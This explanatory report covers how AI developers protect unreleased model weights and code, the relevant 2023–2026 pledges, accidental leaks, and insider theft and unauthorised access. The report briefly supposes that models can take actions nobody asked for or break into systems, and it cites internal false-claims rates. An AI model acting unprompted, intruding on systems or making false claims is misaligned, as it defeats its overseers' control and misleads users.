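# Preventing leaks of unreleased AI models and tools, and how outsiders detect them

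## What developers promised to protect

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold a good deal of unreleased material, including finished models that only their own staff can use, half-trained models, and the code and research methods behind both. In 2023, developers began making public promises to prevent leaks of this material. In July of that year, seven American companies told the White House that they would guard the files of their unreleased models and reward outsiders who found weaknesses in their systems. Other companies and governments adopted much the same wording over the following year.

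Developers have both financial and safety reasons to guard the files. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of the largest training runs at close to $1 billion. A thief who copies the files gets the model without paying for the training. Theft is also a safety risk, because a developer can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse or switch the service off only while the model runs on machines the developer controls.

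### Weights, and the months before release

The promises centre on a model's weights, which RAND, an American research institute, defines as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. They are a very long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A late checkpoint is itself a working model, so a company with one secret model usually has many files to protect.

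In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership on AI sorts releases by how much the developer hands over. Under "open access", the public can have the weights themselves, and people usually call such a model open-weight. Under "restricted API and hosted access", the model is closed, so customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back without ever possessing it. "Closed development" comes earlier, when only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A "research release" puts out a limited model to demonstrate an idea. The Partnership on AI also warns that once others have built on a copy of an open-access model, the original developer has in effect no way to shut their systems down, a warning that applies equally to leaked weights.

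A closed model's weights are unreleased even if millions of people use the model every day, so it matters whether "unreleased" in a pledge describes the weights or the model.

According to Delaney and Acharya, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each used internally for months before their public release. Part of the delay is for safety testing, and part is commercial, because a model that speeds up a company's own programmers and researchers may be worth more as a private tool than as a product competitors can also buy. Their examples from 2025 include an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release, and "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. They also argue that a rival who stole a model after its launch would still be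 behind the leader, and would have to steal the internal model while it was new to catch up.

Developers now often give partners access to a model after internal use and before general release. In spring 2026, Anthropic was giving selected partners its Mythos model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI was doing the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, Digital Today reported from South Korea. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies can see certain models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that developers may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Each arrangement lets more people reach a model before the public can, so the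 Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of security recommendations from an industry body, recommends that firms write clear rules for any third party that tests their models.

### Ways for a model to get out

People use "leak" loosely for several different events. They call for different defences, so it helps to keep them apart.

- A release is the developer's own decision to open a model's weights, or its use, to the public. Example: Meta posts the weights of a Llama model for anyone to download.
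- A leak is any unsanctioned disclosure of a protected model, tool or secret, by accident or on purpose. Example: an engineer uploads internal code to a public website by mistake.
- Theft is the deliberate taking of such material. For weights it requires exfiltration, which means moving the data out of the developer's systems without permission. Example: a hacker copies a weights file from a company server to a rented one abroad.
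- Unauthorised access is use of a model by people not entitled to it, while the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner. Example: a stranger finds a working password and starts putting questions to an unreleased model.
- Distillation is copying a model by querying it. Example: a rival collects millions of answers from a public chatbot and trains its own model to imitate them.

One event can belong under two of these headings. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the company xAI. This was a leak, and anyone who then used the models would have committed unauthorised access.

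Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the rival never needs access to them and may be a paying customer. The defences are to limit how much each customer can query the model and to monitor for accounts with suspicious query patterns. Distillation is a separate problem, and the rest of this report does not cover it.

### The text of the two commitments

The July 2023 pledge, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments, and the third and fourth deal with security. The third commits companies to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to treat the unreleased weights of the models it covers as core intellectual property. It then lists three more specific duties.

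Companies limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it". That may well include an engineer who maintains the inference servers (the computers that hold the weights and produce answers for users), but not a salesperson or a researcher who only needs to query the model.

The developers also committed to setting up "a robust insider threat detection program". An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, and the programme has to detect when one starts to misuse that access, for example by copying unusually large files at night. The programme should be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. Because this standard depends on each company's existing practice, a company that has always protected its secrets poorly could meet it with a weak programme.

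Finally, companies promised to store the weights and work with them in "an appropriately secure environment", to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. The words "work with" extend the duty beyond the archive to the machines on which staff use the weights. The drafters did not specify what "appropriately" means, such as whether the environment should withstand an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service, so there is little to score a company against.

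In the fourth commitment, companies accept that their AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough testing, and promise to encourage outsiders to report them. They can either create bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or add their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws under published rules. A company could meet the commitment by offering a prize for tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, or by extending an existing programme for website flaws to cover its AI systems.

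Companies signed in three rounds. The law firm Slaughter and May listed the first seven. The White House named eight more in September 2023 and announced Apple as the sixteenth the following summer (White House, 2024).

| Round | Companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the industry frontier |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | More powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
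| July 2024 | Apple | Not specified in the announcement |

Meta, which appears in the first row, has given away the weights of its Llama models. This is consistent with the commitment, which allows companies to release weights deliberately. In its September announcement, the White House described the aim as releasing weights "only when intended" and after considering the security risks.

All the signatories intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Whether recent laws meet that condition is debatable.

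### Which models count

The most important change between the rounds, which the last column of the table does not show, was in which models the commitments covered. In July they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covered models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. The wording of the third and fourth commitments did not change.

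Suppose one number could measure a model's power, and the strongest model anyone has released scores 80. A smaller company whose best model so far scores 60 trains a new one that scores 70 and keeps it private. Under the July wording, the company has promised nothing about the new model because it scores below 80, but the September wording requires the company to protect the weights because the model scores above 60. This is probably why the drafters changed the text. Several of the second-round companies, including Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most powerful general model, and on the July terms they might have signed a security promise that never applied to anything they made.

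The September wording can also cover less than the July wording. Suppose the company that released the model scoring 80 has a secret model scoring 90, then trains a cheaper one scoring 85. The July wording covers the cheaper model because it beats everything on the market. The September wording does not, because the company has already produced a better model.

Both versions also contain the word "current", and neither settles what date it refers to. If it means the present day, a secret model drops out of the July scope when a competitor releases a stronger one, even though it is still just as useful to a thief. If it means the date of signing, the scope grows every year until it covers nearly everything a large developer trains. The second reading fits the purpose of the pledge better. But even then, the July wording covers only models more powerful than GPT-4, so it leaves out GPT-4 itself,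 whose weights OpenAI had not published. OpenAI still had good reason to guard those weights, but it had not promised the White House that it would.

### What the wording leaves out

The third commitment is about weights, but a developer could also lose training code, internal coding assistants, private tests, and notes on which experiments worked. Some of this may be worth nearly as much as a model. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year, meaning that the same hardware achieves what would have taken three times as much a year before. A rival who learned the methods could save years. Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see.

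This kind of loss has already happened. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. A company could suffer the same break-in today without violating the wording of the third commitment.

Delaney and Acharya doubt that self-interest is enough to make companies protect their own trade secrets, though the commitment takes this protection for granted when it uses those secrets as its standard. They argue that strong security costs money and slows research, and that some of the work, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Good security also takes a long time to build, which is a problem for a company that waits for a breach before it invests. Because they argue from incentives and do not measure what companies actually spend,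 this does not show that any particular developer neglects its tools. It does weaken the reasonable objection that companies need not promise the government to protect their secrets because they would do so anyway. A promise also gives outsiders a commitment to hold the company to.

The other gap is in the bounty clause, which covers weaknesses in AI systems, and a leak is not quite a weakness. If a researcher finds a working password for an unreleased model in public code, a generous company could treat it as a security flaw and pay for the report under its ordinary bug bounty. But if the researcher finds a copy of the weights on a file-sharing site, nothing in the system is left to fix, and the fourth commitment does not oblige the company to reward the report or even to have an address for it. In the adjacent security commitment, companies promised to prevent unsanctioned release, but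 they did not promise to pay the outsiders who might be first to notice one.

### Later pledges

The broadest wording comes from an early document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that the leaders of the G7 group of large economies agreed on this voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October 2023. Its sixth action keeps the insider threat programme and the secure environment from the White House text, and allows protection to extend to "algorithms, servers, and datasets" as well as weights. It also adds physical security and regular reviews of the measures. The secure environment should reduce the risk of unauthorised access as well as unsanctioned release, so it also covers an outsider who has obtained a password.

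The G7 partly closed the first gap, though "may include" is weak wording for a security rule. But it weakened the commitment on bounties. Developers are only "encouraged to consider" them for weaknesses that outsiders find after deployment, which excludes models still in internal use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce were among the first organisations to publish reports under the code, in April 2025.

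In May 2024, seven months after the G7 code, the drafters at a summit in Seoul went back to the narrower American text of 2023. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, sixteen companies promise to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to encourage third-party discovery of "issues and vulnerabilities". These promises repeat the headings of the 2023 commitments almost unchanged but omit the detail beneath them, which included limiting access by job function, an insider threat detection programme, and bounties or prizes.

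In Seoul, each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, and to explain in it how it would apply measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The scope changed again, to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. In the example above, a secret model scoring exactly 80 falls outside the July 2023 wording but inside the Seoul wording, while the smaller company's model, scoring 70, is again not covered. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed at the White House. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul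 Summit 2024* (2024).

By autumn 2026 governments' attention had shifted from people gaining unauthorized access to models, the concern in 2023, to what models themselves might do. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The Chinese state radio site 央广网 (2026), in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议*, adds that the controls should stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, and that an independent committee of each company's board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

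Six weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed a further declaration in Paris. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has no clause on securing weights or on bounties. Developers do promise to be able to shut a model down before release, during training and internal use. The declaration also sets out plans to share information about serious cyber incidents, which could well include theft of weights. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork and withdraw none of them, so the Seoul promise on unreleased weights still stands for the five companies that signed both (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI).

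## Accidental release

Developers can expose protected material without an attack. An employee may upload the wrong folder or leave a setting unchanged, and outsiders then find the files on a public server. People call this an accidental release, although it is a leak by the definitions above.

The harm from an accidental release depends mostly on what gets out. Information about a model, such as its name or test scores, can spoil a launch and help competitors plan, but it doesn't let anyone run the model. Source code shows how a product works, so competitors can copy the design and attackers can look for flaws. Weights are the model itself, so people who obtain them can run it. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed information about an unreleased model and, five days later, the source code of one of its main products.

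### The Claude Mythos drafts

Anthropic runs its blog on a content management system, software that stores a website's text, images and documents. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, and that staff seem to have forgotten to do so for some documents. The files did not appear on Anthropic's news or research pages, but anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for its stored files and download them without logging in.

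Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the material. Fortune magazine asked Pauwels to assess it, and he estimated that it included close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftover banners and logos. Others were clearly internal, including a PDF about a private retreat for the heads of European companies and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

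The most important file was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described a finished model in a new tier, "Capybara", that was above Anthropic's largest existing models and more expensive to run. According to the draft, the model was far ahead of all others at cyber tasks and would go first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences.

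Fortune told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March, and Anthropic closed public access the same day. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools had played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It also confirmed that the model existed and that a small group of customers was already testing it.

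The direct damage looks small because the drafts gave nobody the model's weights or access to it. (Outsiders later used a preview version without permission, but that was unauthorised access.) Still, any would-be thief could learn from the drafts that Anthropic had finished a model worth stealing. Nolan does not say how long the files had been open or who else had downloaded them, so it is hard to rule out that someone with worse intentions found them first.

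### The Claude Code source map

Claude Code is a program that developers install on their own computers to have Claude write and edit code. The model stays on Anthropic's servers. The program is the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do.

Programmers write such software in a readable form, with descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before a company ships it, a tool usually compresses, or "minifies", the code by shortening the names and removing the comments. A function called "checkUserPermission" might become "a7". Error reports then refer to "a7", which makes crashes hard to investigate, so the tool can also produce a source map, a file that matches each piece of the compressed program to the original. Anyone outside the company who obtains the map can also use it to read the code.

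On 31 March 2026, users found a 59.8-megabyte source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). Anthropic had published that version on npm, a public registry for software packages. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, which anyone could download. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic had made two mistakes, shipping the map in the package and leaving the archive publicly accessible. Fixing only the second might not have helped, because the map also contained the code itself, according to NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*.

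A default setting also contributed to the Claude Code leak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that Claude Code is built on Bun, a toolkit that generates source maps unless a developer turns them off. The project had a list of files to leave out of the package, but according to the security company Trend Micro, the list did not cover source maps. Apple made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it shipped a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active.

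The leaked code contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not launched, including an assistant called KAIROS that keeps working in the background while the user is away. VentureBeat also found internal notes in the code giving one version of the Capybara model a false-claims rate of 29–30%, up from 16.7% in an earlier version. The Hacker News reports that the code revealed one of Anthropic's defences against distillation, which was to add fake tool definitions to requests to spoil the data of anyone copying the model's outputs. That defence presumably works less well now that competitors know to look for it.

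Some developers thought the reaction was overblown. One quoted by InfoQ pointed out that every user already had the minified program, which contained many of the instructions to the model in plain text. A determined competitor could therefore have already worked out much of the harness's design. But the original names and comments save a lot of that work, and minifying removes comments, so notes such as the false-claims figures were probably new to everyone outside the company.

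### Why Anthropic could not get the code back

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time, with a link to the archive. The post drew more than 28 million views. Within hours, people had put copies on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where anyone can make a linked copy of a project, called a fork, with a click. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version from npm, which stopped new downloads there but did not remove the copies on GitHub or on people's own computers.

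Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice. GitHub at first reported applying it to a network of about 8,100 projects, and Anthropic later narrowed the request to one project and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a PC Mag report. In early April, The Hacker News still found the code in a public GitHub project with 82,000 forks. Takedowns also depend on the host's cooperation, and they can't remove what engineers have already learned about the design from reading the code.

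Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code before the 2026 leak. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic removed it. InfoQ says that earlier packages from 2025 contained full source maps and that the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind, while Axios counts it as the second.

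GitHub (2025) published a takedown notice from March 2025 confirming that copies of Claude Code were circulating by then and that GitHub removed a network of 438 projects at Anthropic's request. The notice does not mention a source map or establish how the copiers got the code. Axios links a takedown notice to developers who had reverse-engineered the program by working backwards from the compressed version. The 2025 leak is well reported, but the number of times it happened is uncertain.

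### Storage links and early uploads

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub so anyone could download their image-recognition models. The link used a SAS token, a feature of Microsoft's cloud service that builds permission into a web address, so anyone with the address can open the storage behind it. The person who creates the link chooses which files it opens, whether visitors can change them, and when it expires.

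*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the researchers got all three settings wrong. The link opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and let visitors delete and overwrite files. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after the researchers first posted it. Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data.

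Neither company mentions unreleased weights among the exposed files. The bigger danger to models was tampering. An attacker could have replaced the published model files, which were in a format that can run code when loaded, with malicious versions. Other researchers would then have downloaded these from a page they trusted.

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. Company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. By the time the team deleted the weights, several people had downloaded and reposted them. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that the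 model could effectively never be removed from the internet. The researchers had meant to publish the model but did so before it was tested and approved, so Microsoft lost the chance to fix any problems the test might have found.

Nvidia had a milder accident in December 2025, shortly before launching its Nemotron 3 Nano model. An employee uploaded a parent directory (a folder containing other folders) to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Winkler, in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, says that an attentive reader noticed and that Reddit users learned of the model early, but does not say whether the folder contained the weights.

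Microsoft and Nvidia were both about to give these models away. None of the accidents described here released the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep closed, and file size may be part of the reason. Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, which take up about 63 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times the size of the source map Anthropic accidentally published. Someone would probably notice a file that large in a routine software update. A storage link can expose far more data. The 38 terabytes behind Microsoft's link could have held 600 copies of a model that size, so a carelessly shared link is probably the most serious accidental risk for weights.

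### How to prevent these accidents

The simplest safeguard is to make files private by default. Suppose staff upload 3,000 files that should stay private, and forget to change the setting one time in a hundred. If the default is public, 30 files leak, and nobody at the company notices because nothing looks broken. If the default is private, staff forget just as often, but the result is only that a picture meant for the public is missing from a web page, and someone soon complains.

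Before each software release, a company can run a program that builds the package exactly as users will receive it, lists every file inside, compares that list with the permitted files and stops the release if anything is unexpected. The npm tools include a trial run that lists a package's contents and, according to NodeSource, takes about ten seconds. A list of permitted files is safer than a list of exclusions, which protects only against mistakes someone has foreseen, because it keeps out any new file until someone adds it. Anthropic relied on a list of exclusions that was missing an entry.

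People disagreed about why nobody caught the error. Paz told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, and Anthropic denied this. The denial is not very reassuring, because it implies that the normal safeguards would have let the source map through. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, in its title and reports that he said the team had since improved the automation. This should help only if the automated process checks the contents of each release.

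WizardLM 2 needed a different safeguard, because the researchers uploaded the files they intended to publish. Microsoft required approval, but the researchers were evidently able to upload the model without it. The company could enforce this requirement by letting researchers build and test models but allowing only a release account to post to its public pages. Whoever controls that account would confirm the approval before posting. This would add some time to every launch, and it would do little to stop an employee from deliberately copying the weights and uploading them from a personal account.

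Expiring links limit how long a mistake lasts. Microsoft now recommends that storage links last an hour or less, open as few files as possible and allow only the actions the recipient needs. A company should also cap the lifetime so that users cannot extend it at will. If the original expiry date on the Microsoft researchers' link had stood, the exposure would have ended about 20 months before Wiz found it. An hour is too short for a public download page, so Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, where a link that opens too much would expose only public files.

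Finally, a company can search for its own exposed material as an outsider would, by scanning its public code for working links and keys and trying to open its storage without a password. Microsoft was already doing some of this, and its scanner had found the link that Wiz later reported, but Microsoft says the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. A scan helps only if the company follows up on what it finds, and it has to do so quickly because, as Nolan notes, AI coding tools now make it much easier for anyone to search public systems for forgotten files.

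### "Not a security breach"

Anthropic told several news outlets that the Claude Code leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". This is correct if a breach means that someone broke in. Nobody stole a password or got past a defence, and Shou found the file in a package that Anthropic had published.

Companies have good reasons to distinguish errors from intrusions. After an intrusion, a company must assume that the attacker may still have access, find out how they got in, replace passwords and work out what else they took. After a packaging error, it knows which file was released and can focus on fixing the release process. Customers also need to know which has happened, because an intrusion may put their own data at risk. Staff are more likely to report their mistakes quickly if the company does not treat them as crimes. Cherny took this approach,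 saying that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blaming the process, culture or infrastructure.

Once code is public, people can do the same things with it whether it was leaked by accident or stolen. The AI security company Straiker, quoted by The Hacker News, warned that attackers could now study how data moves through Claude Code and design malicious inputs to match, instead of guessing. Criminals also used the leak as bait, posting fake copies of the code that installed password-stealing software. An accidental leak can be worse than a theft in one respect, because a thief usually keeps stolen code secret, while Anthropic's mistake made it available to competitors and criminals on the same morning.

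US Representative Josh Gottheimer treated the leak as a national security matter. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, he warned that the country would lose its competitive edge if someone replicated Claude (Axios, *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*, 2026). This overstates the danger of the leak, which did not include the weights, because nobody can rebuild Claude from the harness. The warning would be reasonable for a leak of weights, however they got out.

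Anthropic's phrase, "human error", describes the cause of the leak accurately but not much of the harm. Neither of the March leaks broke the 2023 White House pledge, because neither contained weights. But the pledge makes no exception for mistakes, so accidentally leaking a Mythos checkpoint would have broken it.

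## Deliberate leaks, theft and unauthorised access

People also take protected material on purpose, and how they do it depends largely on the access they start with. An employee has a badge, a company laptop and permission to read internal files. An approved recipient, such as a research group or a vendor, has a copy of the model or an account that the developer provided. An outside intruder has no such access and must break in. Developers now also have to consider the model itself, which runs on their machines and can take actions nobody asked for.

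### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and it held encrypted data. People who met there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government.

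The room had no camera to show who had planted the device. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it used its own models to study the recorder and trace it to an employee. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. According to the criminal complaint, he had also repeatedly asked a workplace tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television the following week. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

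Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027 and reports that Alfozan is not charged with espionage, although prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A judge granted him bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

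The charge is for the listening itself, so prosecutors don't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets or that anyone abroad was waiting to receive them. This should make the charge easier to prove than theft or espionage.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of conversations held at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may involve trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, includes both statements. Both could be true, because a recording doesn't prove what someone meant to do with it. If the prosecutors' dates are right, though, most of the recordings can't have come from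 the device OpenAI found, which had been in place for only two days. OpenAI would then have missed several weeks of earlier recording, even though it found that device quickly.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of the employee "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". There is no reason to doubt this, but the reassurance is limited because the FBI was still investigating. A microphone also can't record weights, though it can record discussions of research methods and plans, which the 2023 White House pledge does not cover.

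### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft by an employee of an AI developer also involved no weights. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large models, which gave him access to confidential files about those data centres. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor with these files would still have to train its own model, but it might be able to build a much better supercomputer to train it on.

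Ding planned to do roughly that. In June 2022, a young Chinese company was discussing making him its chief technology officer, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told investors he could copy Google's supercomputer and adapt the design. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Google had safeguards against this, including data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for confidential material. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that Ding got past the software by changing the form of the files before uploading them. They also alleged that he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google entrance while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s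 espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. But the uploads had gone on for about a year, and Ding still had the files and his job more than six months after the last upload.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, who is also handling the OpenAI case, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which the espionage charge requires. Benefiting a private company in China is not the same as benefiting the Chinese state, even though Ding did apply to a government talent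 scheme.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

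The sentence was light, since each theft count carried up to ten years. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That may be a good reason for leniency, but a well-organised thief could presumably take more than the two thousand pages taken from Google. Someone considering a theft worth many millions of dollars may also not be deterred by a year in prison, so developers can't leave the problem to the courts.

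### Researchers and vendors

Developers often have to share a model with people they do not employ. They can share the weights themselves, or keep the weights and provide access through an account. Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, the original model in its Llama series, while Anthropic provided accounts for Claude Mythos Preview. People outside the approved group used both models, with very different results.

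Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another with no central server to shut down. James Vincent of The Verge described the leak in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops.

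Meta had screened the applicants, but screening becomes less effective as theVS number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). A model shared with only a few recipients can still leak. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral AI's early customers leaked a model that became known as Miqu.

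The LLaMA leak did less damage than some people feared. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta warning that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware. The following month, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of its successor, Llama 2, so it evidently did not regard the leak as a disaster. That was a judgement about the models of 2023, and Meta could not have reversed the leak if LLaMA had been dangerous.

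In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation through a vendor's environment, the computer systems that one of Anthropic's suppliers used for its work with the company. They could ask the model questions and keep its answers, but they never had its weights.

If the weights had been copied, Anthropic could not have recalled them, but a developer can close an account within minutes of learning that someone is misusing it. If it keeps good logs, it can also see what the intruders asked for and judge how worried to be, which nobody could do for the people who downloaded LLaMA.

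Unauthorised access can be serious even if the developer later cuts it off. An intruder using a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos needs only one good answer to learn of a flaw in somebody's software, and will still know about the flaw after the account is closed. The developer also depends on each vendor to manage its staff and passwords carefully, and may not be able to check that it does. The developer can reduce this dependence by giving every person at a vendor a separate account, closing accounts when a contract ends, and doing its own monitoring for intruders.

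### Outside intruders

An outsider who wants to steal a model's weights has to get into the developer's network, find the right files, gain permission to read them and move a very large amount of data out without being stopped. Intruders range from amateurs to the intelligence agencies at the top of RAND's scale of attackers. Many start by stealing an employee's password and logging in as that employee, so precautions against dishonest staff also work against some outsiders.

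The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. That still seems true a year later. Ding took designs and software, OpenAI has seen no sign that Alfozan took weights, and the people who used Mythos Preview never had its weights. The security company Cathedral did not reach any weights when it got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026.

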